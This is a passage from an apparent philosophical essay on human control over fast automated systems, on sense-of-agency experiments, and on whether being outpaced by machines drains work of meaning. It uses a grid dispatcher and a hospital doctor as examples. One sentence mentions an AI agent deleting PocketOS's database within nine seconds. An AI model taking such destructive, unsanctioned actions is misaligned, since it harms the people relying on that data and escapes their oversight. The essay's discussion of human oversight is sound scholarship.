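- *Tracing:* at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must understand, or be able to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of those effects and her role.

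Neither condition requires anyone to intervene while the system is acting. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time. But they do not think following procedures is enough, because a commander can approve a weapon without understanding it.

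We test for tracking by asking what the system would do if the facts or the relevant human reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Suppose the dispatcher's system identifies hospitals by a label in the billing records. It protects every hospital as long as the labels are right. But if a hospital opens a ward across the street under a new account, the system will cut off the ward's power, because it tracks the label rather than the patients' need for power.

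The system may therefore track some reasons and miss others. It responds to the needs of correctly labeled hospitals and to the unfairness of repeatedly cutting off the same district, but not to the people in the school hall. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how much responsiveness is enough, because that depends on the setting. They also suggest changing the surroundings so that hard cases come up less often. Separate lanes, for example, would keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. The city could do this by putting a generator in every building it uses as a shelter.

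The dispatcher meets the tracing condition if she understands the system well enough. But suppose only the manufacturer's engineer knows about the billing labels, and he assumes the utility checks them. The dispatcher knows the public will hold her to account, but she wrongly thinks the system can recognise a hospital. Each has half the required understanding, so on this evidence nobody meets the condition.

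Some people would reject an account that sets no requirement about timing. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) note that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, but they want people to make the final decision in high-risk operations, such as those of surgical robots and autonomous weapons. That rule may work when a decision can wait, but not in the first second of a grid failure.

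The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons the system must follow. If a regulator wrote the list and the manufacturer's staff understood the system, the grid would meet both conditions for meaningful human control even if the dispatcher had no influence. Meeting the conditions therefore does not guarantee that the people who work with the system, or live with its effects, have any part in controlling it.

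### When the instruction is wrong

The accounts so far give advance decisions a good deal of credit, but standing instructions have practical faults that weaken the control of the people who write them. Those people cannot foresee every case. Liu and Xu describe a "rule blind zone", which a machine enters when its surroundings change beyond the scope of its preset rules, and it then needs a person's flexible judgement. A fast system can enter this zone and act before anyone notices.

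Instructions given in advance also become outdated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people must keep resetting their goals as circumstances change. A heating system powerful enough for any winter will not keep a room comfortable if its thermostat measures the temperature only once a year.

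We can estimate how far behind an instruction will be. If circumstances change materially every $T$ months and a revision takes $L$ months, then a new version is already out of date when it takes effect, by about

$$\frac{L}{T} \text{ changes.}$$

Suppose the city changes in some important way every month, and the utility needs three months to consult hospitals, approve a new list and install it. If staff start a new revision every month, the installed list is always about three changes out of date. If they finish each revision before starting the next, it is between three and five changes out of date. A faster control system does not help, and it can apply an old rule more often. At 2,000 actions an hour, the system would perform more than four million actions in three months.

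The dispatcher can reduce this problem by separating her priorities from the facts they depend on. She can write the rule that hospitals keep their supply longest, which may remain a good rule for fifty years. The system can then take the list of hospitals from live records, since a fixed list could be wrong within days. She should not revise the rule every week, because then the hospitals could no longer plan around it. But general rules leave more to interpretation, and a person or the system has to decide, for example, whether a care home with patients on ventilators counts as a hospital.

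So it is important that the dispatcher can see how the system applies her words. Suppose her rule forbids disconnecting a district twice in a week, and the system counts weeks from Monday to Sunday. It could disconnect a district on Sunday night and again on Monday morning without breaking the rule. She would correct this as soon as she noticed it, but she may never notice if her reports show only how many districts lost power each week.

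A person would not necessarily gain control by making every decision herself. Chin and colleagues discuss what Di Nucci calls the "control paradox", in which people sometimes have to give up control over details to keep control over larger aims. They compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock without controlling each sheep. This is a fair defence of delegation, but the shepherd can see where the flock is going, and a person may not be able to follow an AI system that acts faster than she can decide.

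### Laws, wills and constitutions

Defenders of advance decisions can reply that people have long lived with these faults. Legislators cannot foresee every case, old constitutions govern societies their drafters could not have imagined, and people who make wills are dead when their instructions take effect. Yet we readily say that a woman left her house to her niece, which would be false if people could act only through events they were able to correct.

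The reply shows that a person can do something important by giving an instruction even if she cannot affect how it is carried out. It does not show that the dispatcher's list works as well as a law or a will, which usually has people to interpret it. Aristotle argued that when a general law fits a case badly, a judge should correct it by asking what the lawmaker would have said had he been present. An executor who finds that a will names a charity that has closed can ask a court what to do before paying out the money. On the grid, nobody has time to ask what the dispatcher would have said about the school hall.

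A more capable system might work through that question itself. Instead of matching labels, it could consider why she put hospitals first and conclude that the hall should keep its power too. It might do this better than a tired official, and it would come closer to meeting the tracking condition, but it would also be making more of the decision. Judges publish their reasons, so legislators can see how courts interpret a law and change the law if they disagree. The dispatcher would need a similar record of how the system had interpreted her list, and time to read it.

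The number of cases also matters. When a court misreads a new law, lawyers can appeal after the first few judgments, but a fast system could repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone reads the first report. This is less of a problem for the blackout list, because lines seldom fail and the dispatcher can study each failure afterwards. The problem is much greater for the system's routine switching, where she can check only one action in a hundred.

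## How timing affects the feeling of having acted

The dispatcher may have cut off the two districts through her October list and still feel, as she reads the alert, that the cutoff simply happened. Someone else might feel in charge of an event that would have gone the same way without her. People often rely on the feeling of having acted to judge how much control they have, so it matters how a fast system changes that feeling. Psychologists and engineers have measured how it changes with timing, sometimes by having a machine move people's fingers before they could move them themselves.

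### Ratings and intentional binding

As Haggard explains in *Sense of Agency* (2026), people can feel they did something they did not do, or do something without feeling responsible for the result. On one influential account of the sense of agency, the brain predicts what a movement will lead to and compares this with what the senses pick up. If the two match, the person feels that the movement was hers.

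The simplest way to measure the feeling is to ask people about it. In most of the experiments below, people rated each movement from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). But as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out, people may give the rating they think the experimenter wants.

*Intentional binding* is an indirect measure of the feeling of having acted. A person watches a clock hand that goes round about every two and a half seconds, presses a key whenever she likes, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or, in separate rounds, when she heard the tone. Researchers compare these reports with those from rounds in which she only presses the key or only hears the tone. When the key causes the tone, people tend to judge the press as a little later and the tone as a little earlier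 than they otherwise would. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, tested 48 people and found average shifts of 36 milliseconds for the press and 86 for the tone, so the 250-millisecond gap seemed to last only about 128 milliseconds.

Many studies have found that the feeling of having acted weakens gradually as the delay between an act and its effect grows, according to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with artificial agents. Early experiments found that binding weakened too, but later results are less consistent. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual reality study, tested delays of 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds and found no binding at any of them. At the two longer delays, people even judged the gap to be shorter after passive movements than after active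 ones.

Researchers also dispute whether binding has much to do with agency. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* summarises evidence that it occurs whenever people perceive a cause and its effect, whether or not anyone intended the effect. Nagai and colleagues' results give this view some support. When an electric pulse moved people's fingers for them, they still judged the tone to come 57 milliseconds earlier than it did. When the pulse only made their skin tingle and nothing moved, the shift was 72 milliseconds. Only the shift in the perceived time of the press seemed to distinguish voluntary movements from the others, and in a second experiment it did not appear reliably for movements that people made themselves and rated as their own. Ratings have their faults, but they at least concern the feeling of agency itself, and the experiments on speeding people up mostly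 use them.

### Moving people before they can move

People take about a quarter of a second to tap a target when it appears. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, asked whether a machine could make them faster without taking away their feeling of having acted. They attached electrodes to the forearms of 12 people, so that a pulse would bend the ring finger and tap a touchscreen. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling. In each of 50 trials, participants tried to tap the target as quickly as possible and rated the tap. The pulse came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after.

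When the pulse came just as the target appeared, people felt almost no agency, giving an average rating of 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the average was 6.81, but the pulse no longer made them faster. The useful range was in between. Taps that came up to 80 milliseconds sooner than the person's usual reaction averaged 5.13, while those that came 160 milliseconds sooner averaged only 1.89.

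Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to everyone's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If $g$ is the number of milliseconds gained, the expected rating is roughly

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.017\,(g - 77.6)}}$$

The curve puts the feeling of agency at 0.79 with no gain, 0.5 with a gain of about 78 milliseconds and 0.2 with a gain of 160. The often-quoted 80 milliseconds is therefore about the halfway point, where much of that feeling is already lost. Kasahara and colleagues chose it as an even compromise between speed and agency.

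They then tested that setting on 12 new people, with a pulse 160 milliseconds after the target appeared. The pulse made people tap faster than they did unaided. They felt more agency than when the pulse came immediately, but less than when they tapped unaided. The same 12 people also received the pulse while relaxing their hand. Their fingers tapped about as fast as when they were trying to tap, but their average agency rating was 1.1. The pulse set the speed in both cases, and people felt they had acted only if they had meant to tap.

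Kasahara and colleagues suggest that this works because people take around 200 milliseconds to become aware of an intention to move. If a pulse moves someone shortly before they would have moved themselves, they can feel that they made the movement. One participant said that when he gave a 7, he had not noticed the pulse moving him.

A separate team, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), repeated the procedure with 13 people in *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation* and found a smaller margin, with an average half-way point of 46.8 milliseconds. Individual results ranged from 121.7 milliseconds to slightly below zero, where the person lost half the feeling without gaining any time. In a shooting game with the timing set in this way, average ratings of agency ran from 3.3 to 4.7, compared with about 7 without stimulation. Kim and colleagues describe this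 as preserving the sense of agency, which seems to overstate the result.

In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) tried to speed up a movement without forcing it. When a signal told the person to press a key, a magnetic coil held over the part of the brain that controls the hand gave a pulse too weak to move a muscle. The pulse was meant to make the brain cells readier to fire, so that the person's own command would take effect sooner. The 12 participants felt about as much agency as when the coil stimulated a region unrelated to movement, and far more than with muscle stimulation. But they were hardly any faster. The main test found no reliable gain in speed, and a second analysis, which allowed for variation between trials, estimated a gain of about 8 milliseconds.

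### When the person has a choice

Participants in the 2019 experiment had nothing to decide. When the target appeared, they wanted to tap it, and the pulse made them do so. Kasahara and colleagues removed choice because people tend to rationalise their choices afterwards, which could have distorted the ratings.

In *Whose Touch is This?* (2022), Tajima and colleagues reintroduced choice by having 15 participants tap with the left or right hand to choose between two colour words printed in the wrong colours, such as "blue" in red letters. Electrodes on both arms could make them tap the correct answer or the wrong one. When the participant's own answer matched the stimulated one, participants reported more agency for correct answers than for wrong ones, even with identical timing. When the two answers differed, participants attributed the result to whichever tap came first.

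Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Myo Action* that the earlier method overrides people's intentions whenever they have a choice. The device sends the pulse at a fixed time and cannot detect whether the person has decided to move, so her finger moves even if she decides not to.

Their alternative stimulates her muscle only after she has begun to contract it. Electrical activity in a muscle begins some tens of milliseconds before the movement it causes. Their device detects this activity and stimulates the same muscle within about 0.3 milliseconds. This can still save time because a voluntary contraction recruits small, slow muscle fibres first, whereas an electric pulse recruits the large, fast ones along with them. In a simple reaction test, 12 people averaged 175 milliseconds with the device and 199 without it, a gain of about 23 milliseconds.

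Participants then had to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. On green, the average rating was 5.3 with the new device and 3.5 with the older method. On red, the averages were 6.1 and 1.5. The older method made people tap on red almost every time, and one of them said, "I tried not to move". The new device sometimes fired by mistake, but people responded correctly in 89% of trials.

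The rating on green was low even though the pulse did what people wanted there and made them only about 26 milliseconds faster than in practice. Going by the 2019 curve, such a small lead should have weakened their feeling of having acted only slightly. Perhaps being overridden on red made them doubt the taps they had intended as well. If so, to feel that an act is theirs, people need both good timing and the experience that nothing happens when they decide against acting.

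### How far ahead a machine can run

In these experiments, people lost much of the feeling of having acted once a machine ran ahead of them by somewhere between 8 and 80 milliseconds. The dispatcher's gap is 29 seconds, more than 360 times the top of that range. The nine seconds in which an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database is more than 100 times the top of the range. The control system could not be timed to do its work within one second and still leave the dispatcher feeling that she had reacted to the failure herself.

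Finger taps may be a poor model for the dispatcher, since she never expected to feel that she was moving the switches. Haggard points out that someone can organise an overseas trip by clicking a button on a website, and that their experience of agency may involve this larger goal as well as the finger movement. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes experiments in which control over the details made no difference to the feeling as long as people controlled the goal. The dispatcher set the goals, so she might feel that she protected the hospitals even though the system did everything that night.

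The order of events is different too. In the muscle experiments, the machine moves the finger before the person would have moved it. With the list, the dispatcher acts first and the effect follows three months later, far longer than the fraction of a second that laboratories usually test. But people can also work out afterwards that they caused something, much as they would work out any other cause. The dispatcher could read the log the next morning, see that the pumps had kept running, and feel that this was her doing.

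The objection is good, though little evidence supports it. Haggard notes that few experiments have examined how people experience complex goals. The tiny margin therefore limits the feeling of having *reacted*, but it does not settle whether people can feel that they acted through a rule they wrote long before.

### Feeling in control without control

The experiments also suggest that people can feel they performed an action without controlling it. In the 2019 work, participants' fingers tapped just as quickly whether or not they were trying to tap, and many still felt they had made the tap themselves.

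These people did intend to tap and would have done so a moment later, so it would be too quick to call their experience an illusion. They were wrong only about what had moved their finger. A fast system could mislead a supervisor in the same way. If it usually does what she would have chosen, she will usually see the result she wanted. She may then feel in control although her decision had no effect, and she would find out only when she wanted something else.

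Good results make the error more likely. Tajima's participants claimed more credit when the answer was right. *It's Not My Fault*, an experiment in which people's actions won or lost money, found weaker binding after losses. If supervisors are similar, a system that performs well will make them feel more in control than they are, and they will feel less responsible when it fails. The dispatcher might feel that she had saved the hospitals but that the system had left the school hall in the cold, though both outcomes followed from the same list.

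People can also have control without feeling it. Haggard observes that a court may find guilty a defendant who did not experience the act as his own. The dispatcher may feel like a bystander during the blackout even if she had a part in it, and feeling in control would not show that she had one.

### Buttons that do nothing

Suppose the utility learns that its dispatchers feel like bystanders and gives them a "Confirm" button. When a line fails, the system disconnects a district at once, but the dispatcher's map shows the district as lit until a fraction of a second after she presses the button. She means to disconnect the district, presses the button, and promptly sees what she expected. The disconnection would probably feel like her own act, although the district had already been without power for half a minute.

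Such a button may be useful. In the 2026 experiment, three people said they lost interest in the task when the older method kept moving them against their will, and one "just stopped paying attention". A dispatcher who feels useless may stop reading alerts and miss the one about the third district, which she could still save. Some of these buttons are also harmless. At some pedestrian crossings, the lights run on a fixed cycle for part of the day. Pressing the button then has no effect on when they change, but it may make the wait easier to bear.

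The Confirm button would do more damage. If the dispatcher believes that no district loses power without her approval, she has less reason to revise the October list, which is where she actually has influence. The log would show a human confirmation for every disconnection, so at the public meeting she could take the blame for a decision she never had the chance to make. If she later discovered the trick, she might also stop trusting the halt button, which works. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine also has reason to refuse this smaller version of it.

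In the 2026 experiment, Tanaka and colleagues got higher ratings with a device that waited for people to start moving and mostly stayed inactive when they chose not to. The experiment therefore doesn't support faking control to keep people attentive either.

The utility could instead label the button "Acknowledge" and tell the dispatcher that pressing it only records that she has read the alert. She would probably no longer feel that she had cut the power, but she would have a reason to keep reading, and the utility would find out how long she takes.

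## Accounts on which meaning requires making a difference

A hospital patient's blood pressure suddenly falls. He may be bleeding, have an infection, or be reacting to an antibiotic that a nurse started ten minutes ago, and each cause needs a different treatment. The hospital's automated system diagnoses an allergic reaction, stops the antibiotic and gives him adrenaline through his drip. The doctor at his bedside has not seen this. She listens to his chest, finds a rash, checks when the antibiotic began, and a minute later reaches the same diagnosis. When she turns to order adrenaline, his blood pressure is already rising.

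Her work was sound, but it changed nothing. She did nothing wrong, and she need not be less happy, since she is glad he is recovering. If her work lacks something, it is probably meaning. One such minute matters little in a whole life, but if nearly all her cases went this way for thirty years, many people would think her career less meaningful than that of an earlier doctor who did the same work and whose patients recovered because of it.

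### Engaging with something worthwhile

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), the philosopher Susan Wolf discusses things people do out of love, such as staying up all night to sew a daughter's Halloween costume. The parent doesn't do this for her own benefit, and no duty requires it. Wolf thinks that a readiness to act for such reasons is central to a meaningful life. She writes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to care about something worth caring about and engage with it actively. Someone who happily does crosswords all day cares about the wrong thing. Merely recognising and approving of something valuable is too passive, because a person has to create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise actively affirm it.

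The doctor cares about her patients, and they are worth caring about. She did not protect this one, but working out what was wrong with him is more than passive approval and might count as honouring the value of his life. Her lateness therefore violates Wolf's condition of active engagement only if the engagement has to succeed. Wolf did require some success in another essay, "The Meanings of Lives". One of her examples of a life at risk of meaninglessness is that of a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when someone else announces a medical breakthrough a few weeks before he would have got the same results. The doctor is repeatedly in a similar position, though she is late by a minute rather than a few weeks.

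Thaddeus Metz puts less weight on how a person feels about what she does. On his account, a life gains meaning when someone uses her reason well on the most fundamental matters in human life, including morality, enquiry and creativity. Caring about the work can add meaning but isn't necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a Mother Teresa who is bored by her charity work but whose life is still somewhat significant.

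The doctor used her reason well. But Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, reports that Nick Bostrom reads Metz as also requiring that a person's orientation towards the good produce actual value in the world. Her diagnosis came too late to meet that requirement. Consequentialists about meaning are stricter still, because they care only about good results, so by their standard her diagnosis added nothing.

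Some philosophers now doubt that meaning always depends on doing something. The encyclopedia mentions recent arguments that being loved, or even resting, can add meaning to a life. The doctor may have love and rest, but neither would make her thirty years of diagnoses more meaningful.

### What the doctor achieved

Gwen Bradford's analysis of achievement shows why people might disagree about this case. For Bradford, an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes its product. "Competently" means that the person understands what she is doing well enough that the result is not luck. Winning the lottery is not an achievement, since buying a ticket is easy and no skill connects it to the prize.

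If the product is a correct diagnosis, the doctor has achieved something, because reaching it was difficult and she knew what she was doing. If the product is the patient's recovery, she has not, because nothing she did caused it. The recovery seems the better choice of product, since she was diagnosing him in order to treat him. If someone had told her halfway through that he already had the right drug, she would have had much less reason to go on.

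In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) argues that people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. He then imagines other machines to supply whatever the experience machine leaves out. A transformation machine would turn its user into whatever sort of person he wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result that its user would have produced. Nozick still finds something wrong with these machines, and is disturbed most by "their living of our lives for us".

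The doctor whose decision came too late doesn't need the first two machines, because she examined a real patient and is already skilful and kind. But the hospital system acts much like a result machine for her, since the patient received exactly what she would have given him. Someone who wanted only good results would have no complaint. Nozick suggested that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality, and he later wrote that this contact includes changing reality as well as exploring and responding to it. On this view, the doctor lacks part of what people want, because she responded to reality without changing it.

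In one respect she is worse off than the user of a result machine. That machine's results depend on what its user would have done, so a kind user would affect the world differently from a cruel one. But the hospital system would have given the adrenaline no matter who was on duty.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

*Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* argues that wanting a meaningful life is wanting to produce something of value oneself, not just wanting someone to produce it. In its example, two scientists, Andy and Beth, each have a plan for finding a cure for cancer, but there is only enough money for one of them. If Andy wanted only a cure, he would gladly give up the money whenever Beth's plan was better. But he probably also wants to find the cure himself.

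Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (republished in his university's magazine, Life & Letters, 2026), calls it narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. His essay also leaves room for a better version of this wish. It is reasonable to grieve the loss of the local dialects in the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live, but even the old people there don't want to go back to the days when they could not be sure of a meal. Similarly, the doctor can be sorry that she didn't help without wishing that the patient had waited for her.

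Lederman, a philosopher, grew up admiring discoverers, including Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated to be second. He now thinks being first has no value in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think less of Fleming's life, because he relieved a great deal of human suffering that the alien had not.

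This is persuasive about Fleming, but it doesn't help the doctor, whose diagnosis had no consequences. It does identify her problem more exactly. Suppose the system had made the diagnosis first but had no connection to the drip, and the doctor had not seen its answer. She would still have been second, but she would have saved the patient. The system keeps her from making a difference by acting before she can, and a faster diagnosis alone would not have done that.

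### The achievement gap

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation is opening an "achievement gap" at work. They judge an achievement by how valuable its output is, how much the person, rather than luck, contributed to it, how much time and effort she committed, and how freely she did so. Automation tends to reduce the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm no longer has to plan anything. People who maintain the machines are like a touring musician's road crew, who matter to the concert but don't perform it.

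Supervisors keep more of the credit, though not all of it. Danaher and Nyholm discuss AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had learned to find moves that surprised its programmers, so they could take credit for building it but not for the moves.

The doctor who is too late still has her whole job, works as hard as ever, and pursues an aim as valuable as before, so none of these descriptions fits her. She loses only her contribution to the result. This may be more frustrating than the warehouse worker's situation, because an easier job at least leaves some energy for other things.

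One critic accepts that automation threatens achievement but denies that it leaves a gap. The term comes from "responsibility gap", which describes cases where a machine does harm and it seems right to blame someone, but nobody deserves the blame. The critic argues that praise works differently. When a machine does everything, nobody seems to deserve praise, and when a person has contributed enough to deserve it, we know whom to praise. That seems correct, and the doctor who arrived too late was certainly not denied any credit she deserved. But she wanted to help the patient, and receiving credit would not resolve her complaint.

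Automation may no longer mainly threaten the jobs people find least rewarding. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared survey ratings of how satisfying and meaningful people found their jobs with two sets of estimates of how exposed those jobs were to automation, covering 417 occupations. With the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to have the lowest ratings. With the 2023 estimates, which took language models into account, this pattern weakened or even reversed, and the jobs under threat included teaching, therapy and senior management. However, an exposed job is not necessarily one in which people act too late, and the surveys measured how people felt about their work rather than whether it made a difference.

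Danaher and Nyholm suggest remedies such as leaving people a creative part in the final product, treating achievements as the work of a team, or looking for achievement outside work. Some philosophers doubt that other activities can fully make up for the loss, because an activity gets much of its meaning from a person's history with it. For example, a 55-year-old doctor can take up pottery and enjoy it, but she has no history with it comparable to the thirty years she spent learning to treat people who needed her.

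### Bostrom's two kinds of redundancy

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers an extreme case, a "post-instrumental" world where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. As Hammerton explains, Bostrom distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, where machines do virtually all paid work, from *deep redundancy*, where even the things people do for their own improvement have no practical point. For example, tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and a machine could put new knowledge straight into their brains. Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure would largely solve the problem of shallow redundancy, and he spends most of the book on deep redundancy.

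Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes how Bostrom offers different purposes to people with different standards. Those who object only to artificially induced bliss could spend their time appreciating art or scientific truths. Those who want a real chance of failure could take up sport. For people who insist on making a difference to someone else, Bostrom imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb prevents the sadness. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and it is hard to disagree, since the first person could remove the need for the climb by not making the pledge. People with the strictest standards are left with religious ritual, or with duties such as honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

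Slower people can still make a difference when what someone needs is the attention of a particular person. The grandmother wanted her own family to remember her and did not care how quickly, so a faster machine could not do it in their place. Likewise, the patient may want his own doctor to sit down and tell him what happened, and a message from the system an hour earlier would not give him that. But most urgent work is like giving the patient adrenaline, which he did not need from anyone in particular.

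Bostrom also asks why we should have to produce good things at all. Perhaps loving and appreciating the good that already exists is enough for a meaningful life. Wolf would probably think this too passive. Hammerton objects that Bostrom describes a plausible theory on which appreciation would be enough but does not defend it systematically against its rivals. He also asks how to weigh the pleasures of Bostrom's utopia against a shortage of meaning. Bostrom therefore offers the late doctor a possible way out, but not much reason to believe in it.

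*All Play and No Work?* (2025) is gloomier, arguing that the mere existence of more efficient AI systems would undermine the meaning of human research and art, even if people continued doing them, and that this gives us some reason to slow AI development. In medicine, the mere existence of such systems doesn't seem enough to undermine meaning. A village doctor without access to a city hospital's faster system still saves her patients, and the system's existence doesn't make her work less meaningful. The argument works better for research, because a proof that a machine finds in one place can soon be available everywhere.

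### A better judge who comes too late

Redundancy and lateness are easy to confuse because both leave a person with nothing to add. Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo illustrates redundancy. He had as much thinking time as the program, which had to wait for his move before making its own. He lost because it played better, and more time might not have changed the result.

The doctor could be late without being redundant. Suppose she diagnoses 95 out of every 100 such patients correctly and the system only 90. The right treatment saves 90% of patients if they get it at once, but only 60% if they get it a minute later, and the wrong treatment saves nobody. If the system acts alone, it saves

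$$100 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 = 81 \text{ patients,}$$

and if everyone waits for the doctor, she saves

$$100 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 = 57.$$

She is the better judge, but the patients are still much better off with the system. She cannot close the gap by improving, because even if she never made another mistake, she would save only 60 patients.

A hospital could therefore honestly tell her that the system took over because it was good enough and fast enough, but not because it was better at diagnosis. She might find that easier to accept than Lee Sedol found his defeat, because it doesn't imply that she is less skilled. Or she might find it harder, knowing that her extra skill would save lives if there were time to use it.

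The hospital could let her contribute by making the system wait. But in this example, 24 more patients in every hundred would then die, and it is hard to see how contributing in this way could make her career more meaningful.

### Replaceable people

All this assumes that making a difference matters to meaning, and there is a serious objection to that. By the usual test, an act makes a difference only if the outcome would have been different without it, and very few acts pass. In an election that one side wins by 60,000 votes to 50,000, no single voter changed the result. An army can usually find another soldier to stand guard. If Darwin had never published, the world could still have learned of natural selection from Alfred Russel Wallace, who had already arrived at it. If meaning required making a difference in this strict sense, hardly anybody's work would have much meaning, and fast machines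 would be taking away something that few people had.

The test also goes wrong in simpler cases. Suppose a fallen branch traps a child, and two passers-by lift it together, although either could have lifted it alone. If either rescuer had been absent, the child would still have got free, so neither made a difference. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody helped the child.

Legal theorists have a looser test that handles this better. An act contributes to a result if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to bring the result about. Each rescuer's lifting was enough by itself, so both contributed. The voter's ballot and 50,000 others on the winning side were together enough to win, and without hers those votes would only have tied, so she contributed even though her side had 9,999 more votes than it needed.

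The doctor fails even the looser test. Her diagnosis was not part of any set of conditions that led to the patient's recovery, because he was given adrenaline before she made it. She is like a third passer-by who runs up just after the others have lifted the branch. He would have helped, and may deserve as much admiration as they do, but he played no part in freeing the child.

In a single act, being late is worse than being replaceable, because only the replaceable person contributes. A nurse whom any of her colleagues could have replaced still cared for her patients. Most people's sense that their work matters seems to rest on contributing in this way, and they rarely ask who would have done it otherwise.

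Still, contributing to something does not always add much meaning. One vote among 60,000 is a small share, and a worker may be right that nobody would notice if she left. In that respect, a late person can be better off, since a doctor with rare judgement would matter a great deal if the next emergency moved more slowly. The replaceability objection therefore defeats the strict requirement of difference-making, but not the more modest requirement that a meaningful act be among the causes of something good, which a late person's act does not meet.

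### Contributing before or after

The doctor's decision comes too late to affect the patient's recovery, but she might have contributed to it earlier. Suppose that a year ago she helped write the hospital's rule that the system should treat a suspected allergic reaction at once, without waiting for a blood test. Her work was then among the causes of this patient's recovery, and the year in between does not count against her. Similarly, Van Gogh's paintings won most of their admirers after his death, and many philosophers think this added to the meaning of his life.

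Writing a good rule can also be an achievement by Bradford's standard, since it is difficult and its author can understand how the rule will help. Like the dispatcher's October list, a rule is more general than a decision about a single case. The doctor can say that she helped save patients like this man, but not that she worked out what was wrong with him.

There are few rules to write, so a hospital with 400 doctors might need only eight to write them. Danaher and Nyholm point out that creative and supervisory work tends to go to a small elite. Work done in advance can make up for lateness in a few careers, but most of the other 392 doctors will have to contribute in some other way.

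They can also correct the system afterwards. In the earlier example, the system treats 10 patients in every hundred wrongly. If the doctor keeps making her own diagnoses, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she will spot the right answer for 9.5 of those 10 and save 60% of them. Together, she and the system save

$$81 + 10 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 = 86.7 \text{ patients,}$$

which is nearly six more than the system saves alone. She cannot tell in advance which patients those will be, so she has to examine them all. Her diagnosis of the man with the rash did nothing for him, but it belonged to a practice that saves other people.

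The doctor's late diagnosis might even do some good later. Later events can change what an act amounted to. In the encyclopedia's example, taking an axe away from a madman seems a fine thing to have done until he pulls out a machine gun. The change can also be for the better. Suppose a colleague compares the doctor's notes with the system's log and finds that the system relied on the timing of the antibiotic and never registered the rash. He corrects the fault, and the late diagnosis thereby helps to save a patient the following week, who has the same timing and no rash and gets the right treatment for internal bleeding.

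These contributions depend on the system making mistakes that the doctor can find in time. If it improves until it is right 99 times in 100, she will save one extra patient in about every 175, although she works just as hard on each one. A lifeguard may go a whole summer without a rescue, and we would still say that she protected the swimmers, because she would have reached anyone who got into trouble. We would stop saying it if the pool had a net that lifted people out before she could leave her chair. The doctor is still some way from that position, as long as the system misses some patients and she can reach them in time.

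## Accounts on which meaning lies in the activity itself

The doctor whose diagnoses come too late sings in a choir on Thursday evenings. A computer could produce a flawless recording of the concert before the singers took their places, but this would not spoil their evening, because they came to sing. Some philosophers think much of the meaning in a life comes from activities like this. If they are right, people can be far slower than machines without losing much.

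### The contented Sisyphus

In Greek myth, the gods make Sisyphus push a stone up a hill forever, and each time it nears the top it rolls back down. In *Good and Evil* (1970), the philosopher Richard Taylor used this as an image of a meaningless life and asked what would give it meaning. In one version, the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds them into a beautiful, everlasting temple. In another, the stone still rolls back, but the gods give him a substance that makes him want to push stones more than anything else.

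Most people would probably choose the temple. Taylor thought that once it was finished, Sisyphus would have nothing to do but look at it, and would be very bored for eternity. The Sisyphus who loves pushing stones always has one to push. Taylor concluded that meaning comes from within, when people do what they have it in them to do.

Speed does not matter on this account. If the gods built a lift that carried stones up the hill in a second, the contented Sisyphus could ignore it. But too many activities count as meaningful on this account. If a hospital gave the late doctor a drug that made her love writing diagnoses nobody would ever use, Taylor would have to call her career as meaningful as that of a doctor who cured people. Wolf avoids this problem by requiring that people care about something worth caring about. Taylor later changed his mind, and in "Time and Life's Meaning" (1987) he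 put creativity at the centre of a meaningful life. Sisyphus creates nothing by pushing the same stone.

### Activities with no end point

Kieran Setiya divides activities by whether they aim at an end point. Walking home is *telic* because it is over when the walker gets home. Going for a walk is *atelic*, since the walker can stop but never completes it. In *Midlife* (2017), Setiya uses the distinction to explain why successful people can feel empty. Someone who lives for her projects has to wait for the satisfaction of finishing each one, and when she finishes, she loses what gave her a purpose. He advises people to care more about atelic activities, because doing them does not use them up.

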